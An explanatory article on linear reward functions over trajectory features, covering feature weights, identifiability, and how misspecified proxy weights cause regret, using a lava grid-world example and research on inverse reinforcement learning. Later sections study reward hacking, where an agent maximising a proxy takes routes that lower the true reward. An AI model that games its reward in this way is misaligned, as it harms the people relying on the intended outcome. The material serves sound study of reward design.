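# Linear reward functions over trajectory features and the role of feature weights in proxy rewards

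## The formal setup of trajectories, features and weights

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a number, the reward. Someone has to write this rule or fit it to data. A common choice is a linear reward function, in which the designer picks some measurable aspects of behaviour, such as the length of a route or the distance a robot arm keeps from a person, gives each one a weight, and adds up the weighted measurements.

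Choosing the weights is difficult. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not feel able to write down a reward function for driving well. They reported that engineers in industry often adjust the reward function by hand until it produces the behaviour they want. An agent maximises the reward function as written, which may differ from what the designer meant.

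### Decision processes, policies and trajectories

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r assigns a number to each state, and H is the number of steps in a run. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Abbeel and Ng use a version without a fixed end, in which a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) shrinks later rewards.

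An MDP without its reward function is a world model (Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R). It specifies how the world responds to actions but not which outcomes are good. The separation is useful because a designer can use one reward function with many world models, including some she did not have in mind when she wrote it.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state and, where needed, at each time step. Following a policy for one run produces a trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states and actions in that run. If the policy or the world involves chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs.

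### Features, weights and the linear form

A feature map φ takes a trajectory and returns a vector of k numbers, the trajectory features φ(ξ). A weight vector w has the same length and says how much reward one unit of each feature adds or removes. The linear reward function is then

r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ).

For example, suppose a robot crosses a grid of cells to reach a target, and each route has three features: steps taken, grass cells crossed and lava cells crossed. Route A goes round a lawn on dirt and takes eight steps, so its features are (8, 0, 0). Route B cuts across the lawn in five steps, four of them on grass, so its features are (5, 4, 0). Under the weights (−1, −2, −10), route A scores −8 and route B scores −5 − 8 = −13, so A is the better route. The example omits a bonus for reaching the target because it would add the same amount to both scores.

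Applications use the same form with more features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes taxi routes around Pittsburgh with 22 features, which record the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. Designers can write such features by hand, learn them from data or, as Merker and colleagues note, use a language model to extract them from a description of the task.

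Papers use different notation for the same objects. Ziebart and colleagues write θ for the weights, f for the features and ζ for the trajectory. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps θ but writes the features as φ(τ).

### Features that add up over states and features that do not

Many trajectory features are sums over the states in the trajectory. Merker and colleagues first define features for a single state, φ(s), and then set φ(ξ) = Σφ(s). In the grid example, each step onto dirt contributes (1, 0, 0), each step onto grass (1, 1, 0) and each step onto lava (1, 0, 1). The reward is then also a sum, with one term per state, which is the form that standard planning and learning methods for MDPs use.

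Other features describe the trajectory as a whole. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest peak acceleration as a measurable stand-in for collisions. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) divides a robot arm's path into three parts and records the highest and lowest positions of the wrist and elbow in each. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) along a car's whole proposed path, although its features are inputs to a neural network rather than terms in a plain weighted sum. A maximum cannot be computed by adding up a separate value for each state. If acceleration is 3, 2 and 5 over three steps, the peak is 5 but the sum is 10, and the last step changes the peak only because 5 is higher than the earlier values.

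A standard repair is to add the running maximum to the state and count, at each step, only the amount by which the new value exceeds it. For the sequence 3, 2, 5 the increments are 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 5. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) sets out this method in general form and tests it on a simulated lunar lander with a penalty on its top speed. The lander reached a consistently better trade-off between landing score and top speed than one trained with a penalty on the sum of squared speeds. The method requires a larger state, which in the worst case has to hold the entire history of rewards, although a few extra numbers were enough for every objective the paper considered.

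Without such added memory, per-state rewards cannot express some preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this with a world of two states and two actions, where the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Any rewards on state-action pairs that make both desired policies optimal also make it optimal to use the same action in both states. A feature of the whole trajectory that equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise would express the preference.

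*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the linear form does not reduce expressiveness, because φ can itself be non-linear. This is true as long as the designer is free to choose φ. Once she has fixed a list of features, she can only use the weights to trade those features off against each other. Shi and Knox defend the linear form because it keeps computation feasible, people can understand the result, and their method for fitting weights to human preferences relies on geometry that makes sense only in a linear setting.

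### Feature expectations and the value of a policy

A policy can produce many trajectories, so its value is an average. Abbeel and Ng derive a short expression for it, here for a reward that adds up over states:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π).

The first line defines value as the expected sum of discounted rewards. The second substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves w outside the expectation, which is allowed because w is constant. The remaining expectation is the vector μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, or the average feature vector it produces. For runs of fixed length without discounting, μ(π) is E[φ(ξ)], and the argument then also covers whole-trajectory features because it relies only on the linearity of expectation.

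A policy's value therefore depends on the policy only through these k numbers. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under every weight vector, even on a large grid where each policy may specify actions in thousands of states. Suppose one of two eight-step dirt routes passes a sleeping dog. Both routes have features (8, 0, 0), so no choice of weights on steps, grass and lava can favour the route that avoids the dog. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) argues that trajectories with the same features should count as practically equivalent.

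Policies with similar feature expectations also have similar values. For two policies π and π′, the difference in value is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π′)‖₂, so if the weight vector has length at most 1, feature expectations within ε of each other guarantee values within ε. Abbeel and Ng built their learning method on this bound. The method searches for a policy whose feature expectations match those of a human expert. Such a policy performs about as well as the expert, even if the method doesn't recover the expert's weights.

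A robot that flips a fair coin at the start to choose between route A and route B has feature expectations (6.5, 2, 0). Its value under the weights (−1, −2, −10) is −10.5, halfway between the two routes' values of −8 and −13.

### The noisily rational model

People do not always choose the best option, and any method that infers weights from human choices has to allow for this. The usual allowance is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

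P(ξ | w) = exp(β wᵀφ(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β wᵀφ(ξ′)).

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliable the chooser is. For routes A and B, whose rewards differ by 5, the model gives A a probability of 99.3% at β = 1, about 62% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that as β grows without limit, only the best options keep any probability, and a choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward. They also extend the model beyond trajectories to corrections, switching a robot off and writing a reward function. Inverse reward design depends on the last of these extensions.

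Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form differently. Among all distributions over paths that match the observed feature averages, they chose the one that adds no further preference between paths. After they fitted this model to the taxi data, its most likely path shared 78.8% of the distance of the routes drivers took on test trips, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The best competing method that learned weights reached 77.7%, so learning weights accounted for much of the gain, whichever method was used. Their formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random transitions, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

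One known fault of the model is that adding near-copies of one option lowers the probability it assigns to the others. If the grid had a second route with B's features, A's probability at β = 0.1 would drop from 62% to 45%, even though nothing about A had changed. Bobu and colleagues tested this with online participants. When there was one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. When the right side had two more similar routes, the noisily rational model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

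Another weakness is the treatment of systematic error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decision-making, but object to the habit of fixing β at one value. A fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, but cognitive biases push many people's judgements in the same direction.

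### True weights, proxy weights and the four routes

The true weight vector w* expresses what the designer wants, and the agent does not observe it. The designer writes down a proxy weight vector w̃ and gives it to the agent. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some of the available behaviours differently than the true reward does. Since the available behaviours depend on the world model, the same proxy can be adequate on one map and misspecified on another.

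Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world called Lavaland. Alice, an engineer, expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that trades path length against time on grass. The robot later meets lava, which she did not consider. A reduced version with invented numbers has four routes to the target. Routes A and B are on the map for which Alice designs the reward, and routes C and D are on the map where the robot works. C takes six steps, two of them through lava, and D takes twelve steps around it. The true weights are w* = (−1, −2, −10), and Alice writes w̃ = (−1, −2, 0).

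| Route | Map | Features (steps, grass, lava) | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design | (8, 0, 0) | −8 | −8 |
| B | Design | (5, 4, 0) | −13 | −13 |
| C | Deployment | (6, 0, 2) | −26 | −6 |
| D | Deployment | (12, 0, 0) | −12 | −12 |

On the design map, both weight vectors give A a higher reward than B by the same margin, so Alice would find nothing wrong however carefully she checked the robot's behaviour there. On the deployment map, an agent that maximises the proxy takes route C, which has a proxy reward of −6 against −12 for D, but a true reward of −26.

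The vector (−1, −2, 0) does not show whether its zero was chosen deliberately. In some systems it would be. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, with a weighted average of four scores on the whole trajectory: the safety of the tools used, the safety of their inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. The designer can disable a score by setting its weight to 0. Alice's zero arose differently, because her map contained no lava and any other lava weight would have left the scores of A and B unchanged.

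Views on proxy rewards differ on how an agent should interpret the zero weight on lava. Alice may have judged that lava deserves no penalty, or she may have written the zero for an environment where the value made no difference.

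## What a feature weight encodes and what it leaves open

### Weights as rates of exchange

A feature weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. Alice's proxy subtracts 1 for each step and 2 for each grass cell, so the robot will take up to two extra steps for every grass cell it avoids. Route A avoids four grass cells by taking three extra steps, well under the limit of eight. It would remain the better route as long as the penalty for a grass cell was more than three quarters of the penalty for a step.

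The size of a weight also depends on the unit of measurement. If each cell is two metres wide and Alice measures grass in metres, route B crosses 8 metres of it, and a weight of −1 per metre gives the same penalty of 8. The grass weight now equals the step weight. If she measured in kilometres, the grass weight would be −1,000, and the robot would still behave the same.

A larger weight therefore does not mean a more important feature, although researchers sometimes describe weights this way. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses weights of 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01 on five penalties for a self-driving car. The paper describes these weights, found by trial and error, as defining the importance of each penalty. But one penalty depends on the gap between the car's speed and its desired speed, and measuring that gap in kilometres per hour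 instead of metres per second would require a different weight to produce the same driving.

One can compare the influence of features by multiplying the magnitude of each weight by the range of its feature. Across the four routes, steps vary from 5 to 12, grass cells from 0 to 4 and lava cells from 0 to 2. Under the true weights (−1, −2, −10), these features can therefore change a score by up to 7, 8 and 20, respectively. On the design map alone, the figures are 3, 8 and 0, so lava has no influence there despite having the weight of largest magnitude.

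Exchange rates can expose mistakes that are hard to see in the weights themselves. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres then scores the same as a car that stays parked, and any car that crashes less often scores better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took published reward functions and calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving score the same as staying parked. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at least as well as a parked car.

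### When preferences fit a weighted sum

A fixed rate of exchange is an assumption about the designer's preferences. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that covers multiple objectives, gives conditions under which the assumption holds. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets out the theory at book length, and *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) briefly states the main result.

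The result uses two conditions. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent if the trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the others. For Alice, this means that the number of steps worth walking to avoid a grass cell is the same whether or not the route also crosses lava. An attribute is utility independent if preferences among gambles over that attribute alone do not depend on where the others stand. With three or more attributes, suppose that one of them is utility independent and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the rest. The utility function is then either a sum or a product:

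u(x) = Σᵢ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

1 + k·u(x) = Πᵢ (1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ(xᵢ))

Each uᵢ is a utility function for one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and the kᵢ are scaling constants. The sum applies when the kᵢ add up to 1, and the product applies otherwise.

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, shows that utility is a sum over attributes if a person is indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. In effect, the person may care about the chance of each level of each attribute, but not about which levels occur together.

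A small change to the grid example breaks this condition. Suppose a robot that has crossed lava is hot enough to set grass alight. The first gamble is a coin flip between a route with no grass or lava and a route with one cell of each. The second is a coin flip between a route with one grass cell and a route with one lava cell. Both gambles carry a 50% chance of grass and a 50% chance of lava, so, leaving steps aside, their expected scores are equal whatever the weights (−6 with weights of −2 and −10). Alice prefers the second gamble because it never sends a hot robot over grass. To represent this preference, she would need another feature, such as the number of grass cells crossed after lava.

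In a weighted sum of raw counts, each additional unit also changes the reward by the same amount. If the first few footprints do most of the damage to a lawn, the raw count of grass cells is the wrong feature, though a transformation of it, such as the square root, might work.

In practice, analysts treat the conditions as approximations. Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms reasonable even where the assumptions do not hold precisely. He also describes a case that needed a more general form. Yntema and Klem modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They used a generalisation of the product with eight scaling constants, and found that it agreed satisfactorily with the pilots' own choices in forty pairs of situations.

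### Two learned weight vectors

The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues shows how to express learned weights as exchange rates. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the data to a road network of over 300,000 segments, split it into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. Each trip had its own destination, but all shared the same 22 weights, so trips all over the city contributed to one estimate.

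The fitted weights have no natural unit. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds a mile, and put turns and other kinds of road on the same scale. They also fitted a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The drivers chose as if one more segment were as bad as 1.4 seconds on the interstate, or about 40 metres of it, but the figure is not a measured delay.

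The weights predicted the routes of new trips better than travel time did. The model's most likely path matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of the test trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. This lead was wider than the lead on the average share of distance matched, a less strict test.

A reward model can predict routes well even if its weights do not express what drivers value. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) give the example of a traveller who bypasses a toll road. The traveller may dislike the price, have a school deadline, have no access to a vehicle, lack information or be avoiding congestion. A gap in the GPS record can also look like a bypass. A flexible reward model can absorb any of these causes into its weights. Transport researchers use the weights on time and cost to work out how much travellers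 would pay to save an hour. Tran and colleagues accept this use only if the analyst has first fixed the scale and no omitted cause of the choice varies with time or cost.

Abbeel and Ng learned weights for five driving styles in a simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each style, on a highway where the car moved at a fixed speed and faster than all the other traffic. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, including off the road on either side, and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred lanes further to the right. In the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. The paper lists six of the features:

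| Feature | Nice: share of time | Nice: weight | Nasty: share of time | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | −0.0767 | 11.7% | 0.2340 |
| Off road, left | 0% | −0.0439 | 0% | −0.1098 |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 0.0077 | 6.3% | 0.0092 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 0.0078 | 46.7% | 0.0487 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 0.0318 | 47.0% | 0.0576 |
| Off road, right | 6.6% | −0.0035 | 0% | −0.0056 |

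The sign of the collision weight fits each style, but the sizes of the weights are easy to over-interpret. The nasty driver never left the road on either side, yet the weight for leaving it on the left is about 20 times the weight for leaving it on the right. Each weight vector also has its own arbitrary scale, so although the collision weight is three times as large in magnitude for the nasty style as for the nice one, we can't conclude that the nasty driver cared three times as much about collisions.

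Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although they find that the values generally make intuitive sense. In the simpler version of their method, the weights in each round are the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of a mixture of the policies found so far. A large weight may therefore mean only that the earlier policies were still far from the expert on that feature.

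### What behaviour cannot determine

More data would not remove all of this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two reward functions can lead to the same expert behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The same holds for preferences between trajectories.

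Under a linear reward, a choice between two trajectories depends on the difference in their scores, wᵀ(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)). If a change to the weights leaves every such difference the same, it cannot be detected from choices among the available trajectories.

The design map provides only one difference between feature vectors. Subtracting B's features from A's gives (3, −4, 0), so the gap in score is 3w₁ − 4w₂ + 0·w₃. Because the third entry is zero, any lava weight gives the same gap. The gap also doesn't determine the rate between grass and steps. The weights (−1, −2) produce a gap of 5 in favour of A, but so do (−5, −5), under which a grass cell lowers the score as much as one step instead of two.

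Choices on the deployment map would narrow down the weights but not determine them. The feature difference between C and D is (−6, 0, 2). The weight vectors (−1, −2, −10) and (−5, −5, −22) both favour A by 5 on one map and D by 14 on the other, so they give the same choice probabilities. A third map could separate them. If the shortcut across the lawn had only two grass cells in its five steps, (−1, −2, −10) would still favour the eight-step detour, with a reward of −8 against −9, while (−5, −5, −22) would favour the shortcut, with a reward of −35 against −40.

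Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Even unlimited feedback from one environment constrains the weights only along the feature differences that the environment's trajectories can produce. If another environment produces differences in a new direction, some wrong weight vectors will fit all the feedback from the first environment and fail in the second.

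*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* equivalently describes the undetermined directions as those in which the optimal value has no curvature, which form the kernel of its matrix of second derivatives. For the noisily rational model with a fixed set of routes, this matrix is proportional to the covariance matrix of the features across routes. A direction therefore has no curvature when the corresponding combination of features is the same on every route.

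A feature can have the same total on every trajectory being compared without this being obvious. Suppose Alice rewards progress, measured as the reduction in distance to the target at each step. Every route that starts five metres away and reaches the target makes five metres of progress in total, however indirect it is, so the weight on progress cannot affect the choice among completed routes. Rewarding progress is a simple case of potential shaping, which never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues define potential shaping as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that equals zero at terminal states.

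**Overall scale.** Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking. In the noisily rational model it does change how often the chooser errs, but changing β has the same effect because the model uses only the product βw. Dividing the weights by ten shrinks the gap between A and B from 5 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of choosing A from 99.3% to 62%, just as setting β to 0.1 did. An observer can estimate the product but cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. For this reason, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) standardises recovered weights for scale and shift before comparing them with the true ones.

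If all the weights are zero, every trajectory has the same score, so any expert behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) use the term "degeneracy" for the existence of many rewards that fit the same behaviour. They choose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the same problem for imperfect demonstrators, since a constant reward also fits their behaviour. It selects the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse.

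The noisily rational model can reject the all-zero vector without such a rule if the choices are not random. If someone picks A over B all ten times, the all-zero vector gives this record a probability of 1 in 1,024, while the true weights with β = 1 give it about 94%.

**Constant shifts.** Adding the same vector to the features of every trajectory adds the same amount to every score and changes no ranking. Adding a constant to the features of every state can change rankings, because the constant is added more times in a longer trajectory. Suppose Alice records grass as 0 and all other ground as −1, instead of 1 and 0. This lowers the grass total by 1 per step, which raises the proxy reward by 2 per step under her weights. Route C's proxy reward rises from −6 to 6 and route D's from −12 to 12, so the robot now prefers D only because it is longer. Changing the step weight from −1 to −3 would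 undo the effect. Tran and colleagues therefore treat constant shifts as harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward learner can leave some ambiguity unresolved if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The lava weight, for example, makes no difference to a robot that stays on the design map. But on the deployment map, the robot goes around the lava by route D if the penalty is more than 3 per lava cell, and through it on route C if the penalty is less than 3.

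### Features that vary together

When two features always rise and fall together, behaviour doesn't determine their individual weights. Suppose each step uses one unit of battery, and Alice adds battery use to her list of features. A weight of −1 on steps and 0 on battery gives the same scores as −0.5 on each, or as −3 on steps and +2 on battery. Behaviour determines only the sum of the two weights, which is −1 in all three cases. If the features are nearly equal, the data give a good estimate of the sum but a poor estimate of how it is divided between them.

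The split between steps and battery use matters when the two differ. Suppose a new map has a hill where each step uses two units of battery. The route over the hill takes 6 steps and 12 units, and the flat route takes 8 steps and 8 units. With all the weight on steps, the hill route gets a reward of −6 and the flat route gets −8, so the hill route wins. Dividing the weight equally makes the flat route win, with −8 against −9.

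How weight is split between identical features depends on the learning method. A penalty on the squares of the weights splits it equally, while a penalty on their absolute values is the same for every split of the same total weight in which both weights have the same sign. The taxi features of Ziebart and colleagues have a similar overlap. Every mile of a route counts once under its road type, once under its speed and once under its number of lanes, so adding an amount to all the road-type weights and subtracting it from all the speed weights leaves the cost of every route unchanged. This change preserves the differences between road-type weights but not their ratios.

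Designers who write weights by hand can create the same overlap. Knox and colleagues consider two attributes of a reward function that measure the same outcome a warning sign. For example, if a designer penalises both collisions and damage to the car, the total penalty for a crash is larger than either weight shows.

### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

We can measure how much the evidence leaves open by the volume of the set of weight vectors of length at most 1 that fit it. Larian and colleagues used this measure and tested how the choice of environments affects the result. In one experiment they generated 50 grid maps with lava, all with the same four true weights, and held out ten for testing. A teacher who knew the true weights picked the maps and feedback that would rule out the most alternatives. The learned rewards led to almost no loss of true reward on the unseen maps.

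Feedback on randomly chosen maps left a clear loss. Random pairs of trajectories were often uninformative because they seldom differed in how much lava they touched. Emergency stops did better, since people halt a robot just before it enters lava. The near-perfect result is a best case because it relied on the teacher's knowledge. Alice has no list of maps that includes lava, so she cannot select the map that would reveal her omission.

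The volume counts each weight vector as either possible or impossible. A posterior over weights instead gives each vector a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence given that vector. A wide posterior means many different weight vectors remain plausible.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models. They paired text from a model trained to avoid toxic language with text from an untrained baseline on the same prompts, and turned each text into a vector of features taken from the model's internal representations. They started from a prior centred on zero and used the noisily rational model to infer the weights under which the trained model's texts scored higher. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

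Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which is lower when the posterior is tighter. For a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, it was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with the sequential method, although the two were similarly accurate. So accuracy on the available comparisons was a poor guide to how well the data had determined the weights. The difference also affected behaviour. When they trained the baseline model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds did not have this effect.

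This measure can miss the ambiguity between features that vary together. Bou and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by approximating the posterior with a separate variance for each weight and no covariances. In the example of steps and battery use, this approximation in effect estimates the spread of each weight with the other held fixed. Since the data determine the sum of the two weights, each appears to be precisely known, even though the data don't determine how the sum is split between them.

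## How wrong weights produce bad behaviour

### The loss as regret

A wrong weight does no harm until it changes what the agent does. The loss is then the regret, which is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour the agent chose. If π* is the best policy under the true weights and π̃ is the policy the agent chooses under the proxy, then

regret = w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(π̃) = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̃)).

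On the design map, both weight vectors select route A, so the regret is 0. On the deployment map, the robot takes route C although D is better. The features of D minus those of C are (6, 0, −2). Route C gains 6 reward by saving six steps but loses 20 reward by crossing lava, so the regret is −6 + 20 = 14.

Regret is not proportional to the error in a weight. Alice's lava weight is off by 10. Since the robot changes route at a lava weight of −3, a weight of −4 would have brought the regret to 0 while still being off by 6, and a weight of −2 would have left it at the full 14. Splitting w* into the proxy weights and the error gives

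regret = (w* − w̃)·(μ(π*) − μ(π̃)) − w̃·(μ(π̃) − μ(π*)).

The first term multiplies the errors in the weights by the differences in features, which gives 20 here. The second term is the margin by which the chosen policy scores higher under the proxy, which is 6. This margin is never negative because the agent maximises the proxy, so the regret is at most the first term. An error on a feature that both policies produce in equal amounts adds nothing.

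Doubling w* doubles the regret, so regret has the same arbitrary scale as the weights. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore rescales rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. If C and D are the only options, the robot's regret on this scale is 1, the maximum.

### Directions that raise the proxy and lower the true reward

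Suppose neither weight vector is zero, and let θ be the angle between them. Consider the direction

d = w̃/‖w̃‖ − w*/‖w*‖.

The dot products with d are w̃·d = ‖w̃‖(1 − cos θ) and w*·d = −‖w*‖(1 − cos θ). If w̃ is not a positive multiple of w*, θ is nonzero, so the first is positive and the second is negative. A policy change that moves the feature expectations along d then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

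For Alice's weights, θ is about 77 degrees, and d points towards fewer steps, less grass and more lava. Many other directions also raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, switching from route D to route C gives d = φ(C) − φ(D) = (−6, 0, 2), so w̃·d = +6 and w*·d = −14. If we drew directions at random, w̃·d and w*·d would have opposite signs in θ/180, or 43%, of cases.

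A harmful direction in feature space matters only if the agent can move along it. On the design map it cannot, so both weight vectors favour A over B by the same margin. Karwowski and colleagues allow for this by projecting reward functions onto the directions in which policies can differ before measuring the angle between them. The projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For Alice's two routes, this angle is 0 degrees on the design map and 180 degrees on the deployment map.

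The same geometry explains why a bad proxy can look good at first. The product w̃·w* is 5, so moving along w̃, towards fewer steps and less grass with no change in lava, would raise both rewards, but the deployment map has no such route. In general, an agent can improve both rewards until it reaches the environment's limits. After that, it can raise the proxy only by trading one feature against another, and some of those trades lower the true reward.

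Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds. They drew random pairs of reward functions, blended each pair to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't measure how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

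### Proxies that are safe for every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe regardless of how it is optimised. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may therefore give two policies equal value when the true reward ranks one above the other.

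Their main theorem assumes that the world model has finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the set of policies contains an open set. If an open set contains a policy, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Under these assumptions, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of the functions is constant across the set. This follows from the direction argument, because an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can move slightly in any achievable direction, including a harmful one.

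The set of all policies meets the condition. So does the set of policies whose reward is within some fixed distance of the maximum, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring policies with poor proxy rewards therefore doesn't fix the proxy.

The theorem relies on a form of linearity that holds for any reward that adds up over states and actions. A policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state-action pair, so even an irregular table of rewards is a weight vector with one feature per pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general version without this linearity, using only the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. If a small policy change raises one value and lowers another, a reversed pair of policies exists. The general version also covers agents that have the right reward but a wrong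 model of how the world responds to actions.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies weakens the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward there is then a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A list containing only routes C and D violates this condition, and any proxy that doesn't rank the two routes equally must either agree with the true reward or reverse its ranking.

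Suppose a third route, E, takes eight steps and crosses one lava cell, so its features are (8, 0, 1) and its true reward is −18. Under the proxy (−1, −2, −4), D and E both score −12 and C scores −14. The true rewards of D, E and C are −12, −18 and −26, so the proxy ties D with E but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The robot could still break the tie by choosing E, which would give it 6 less true reward than D.

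If the robot takes D with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, its expected proxy reward is −12.2 and its expected true reward is −13.4. Switching from this mixture to E raises the proxy reward by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 4.6, so the same proxy becomes hackable when the robot can choose at random.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal between two policies even when no realistic training process would encounter both, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. The looser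 definition requires choosing a base policy, and it does not count a policy as hacking if it beats the base policy but falls far short of the best one.

### Wrong weights, stand-ins and omissions

A proxy reward can go wrong because a relevant feature has the wrong weight, because one feature is measured in place of another, or because a feature is missing. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a similar classification. It calls the first fault "misweighting". Its "ontological" category includes most substitutions and the only missing feature among its examples. A third category, "scope", covers measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

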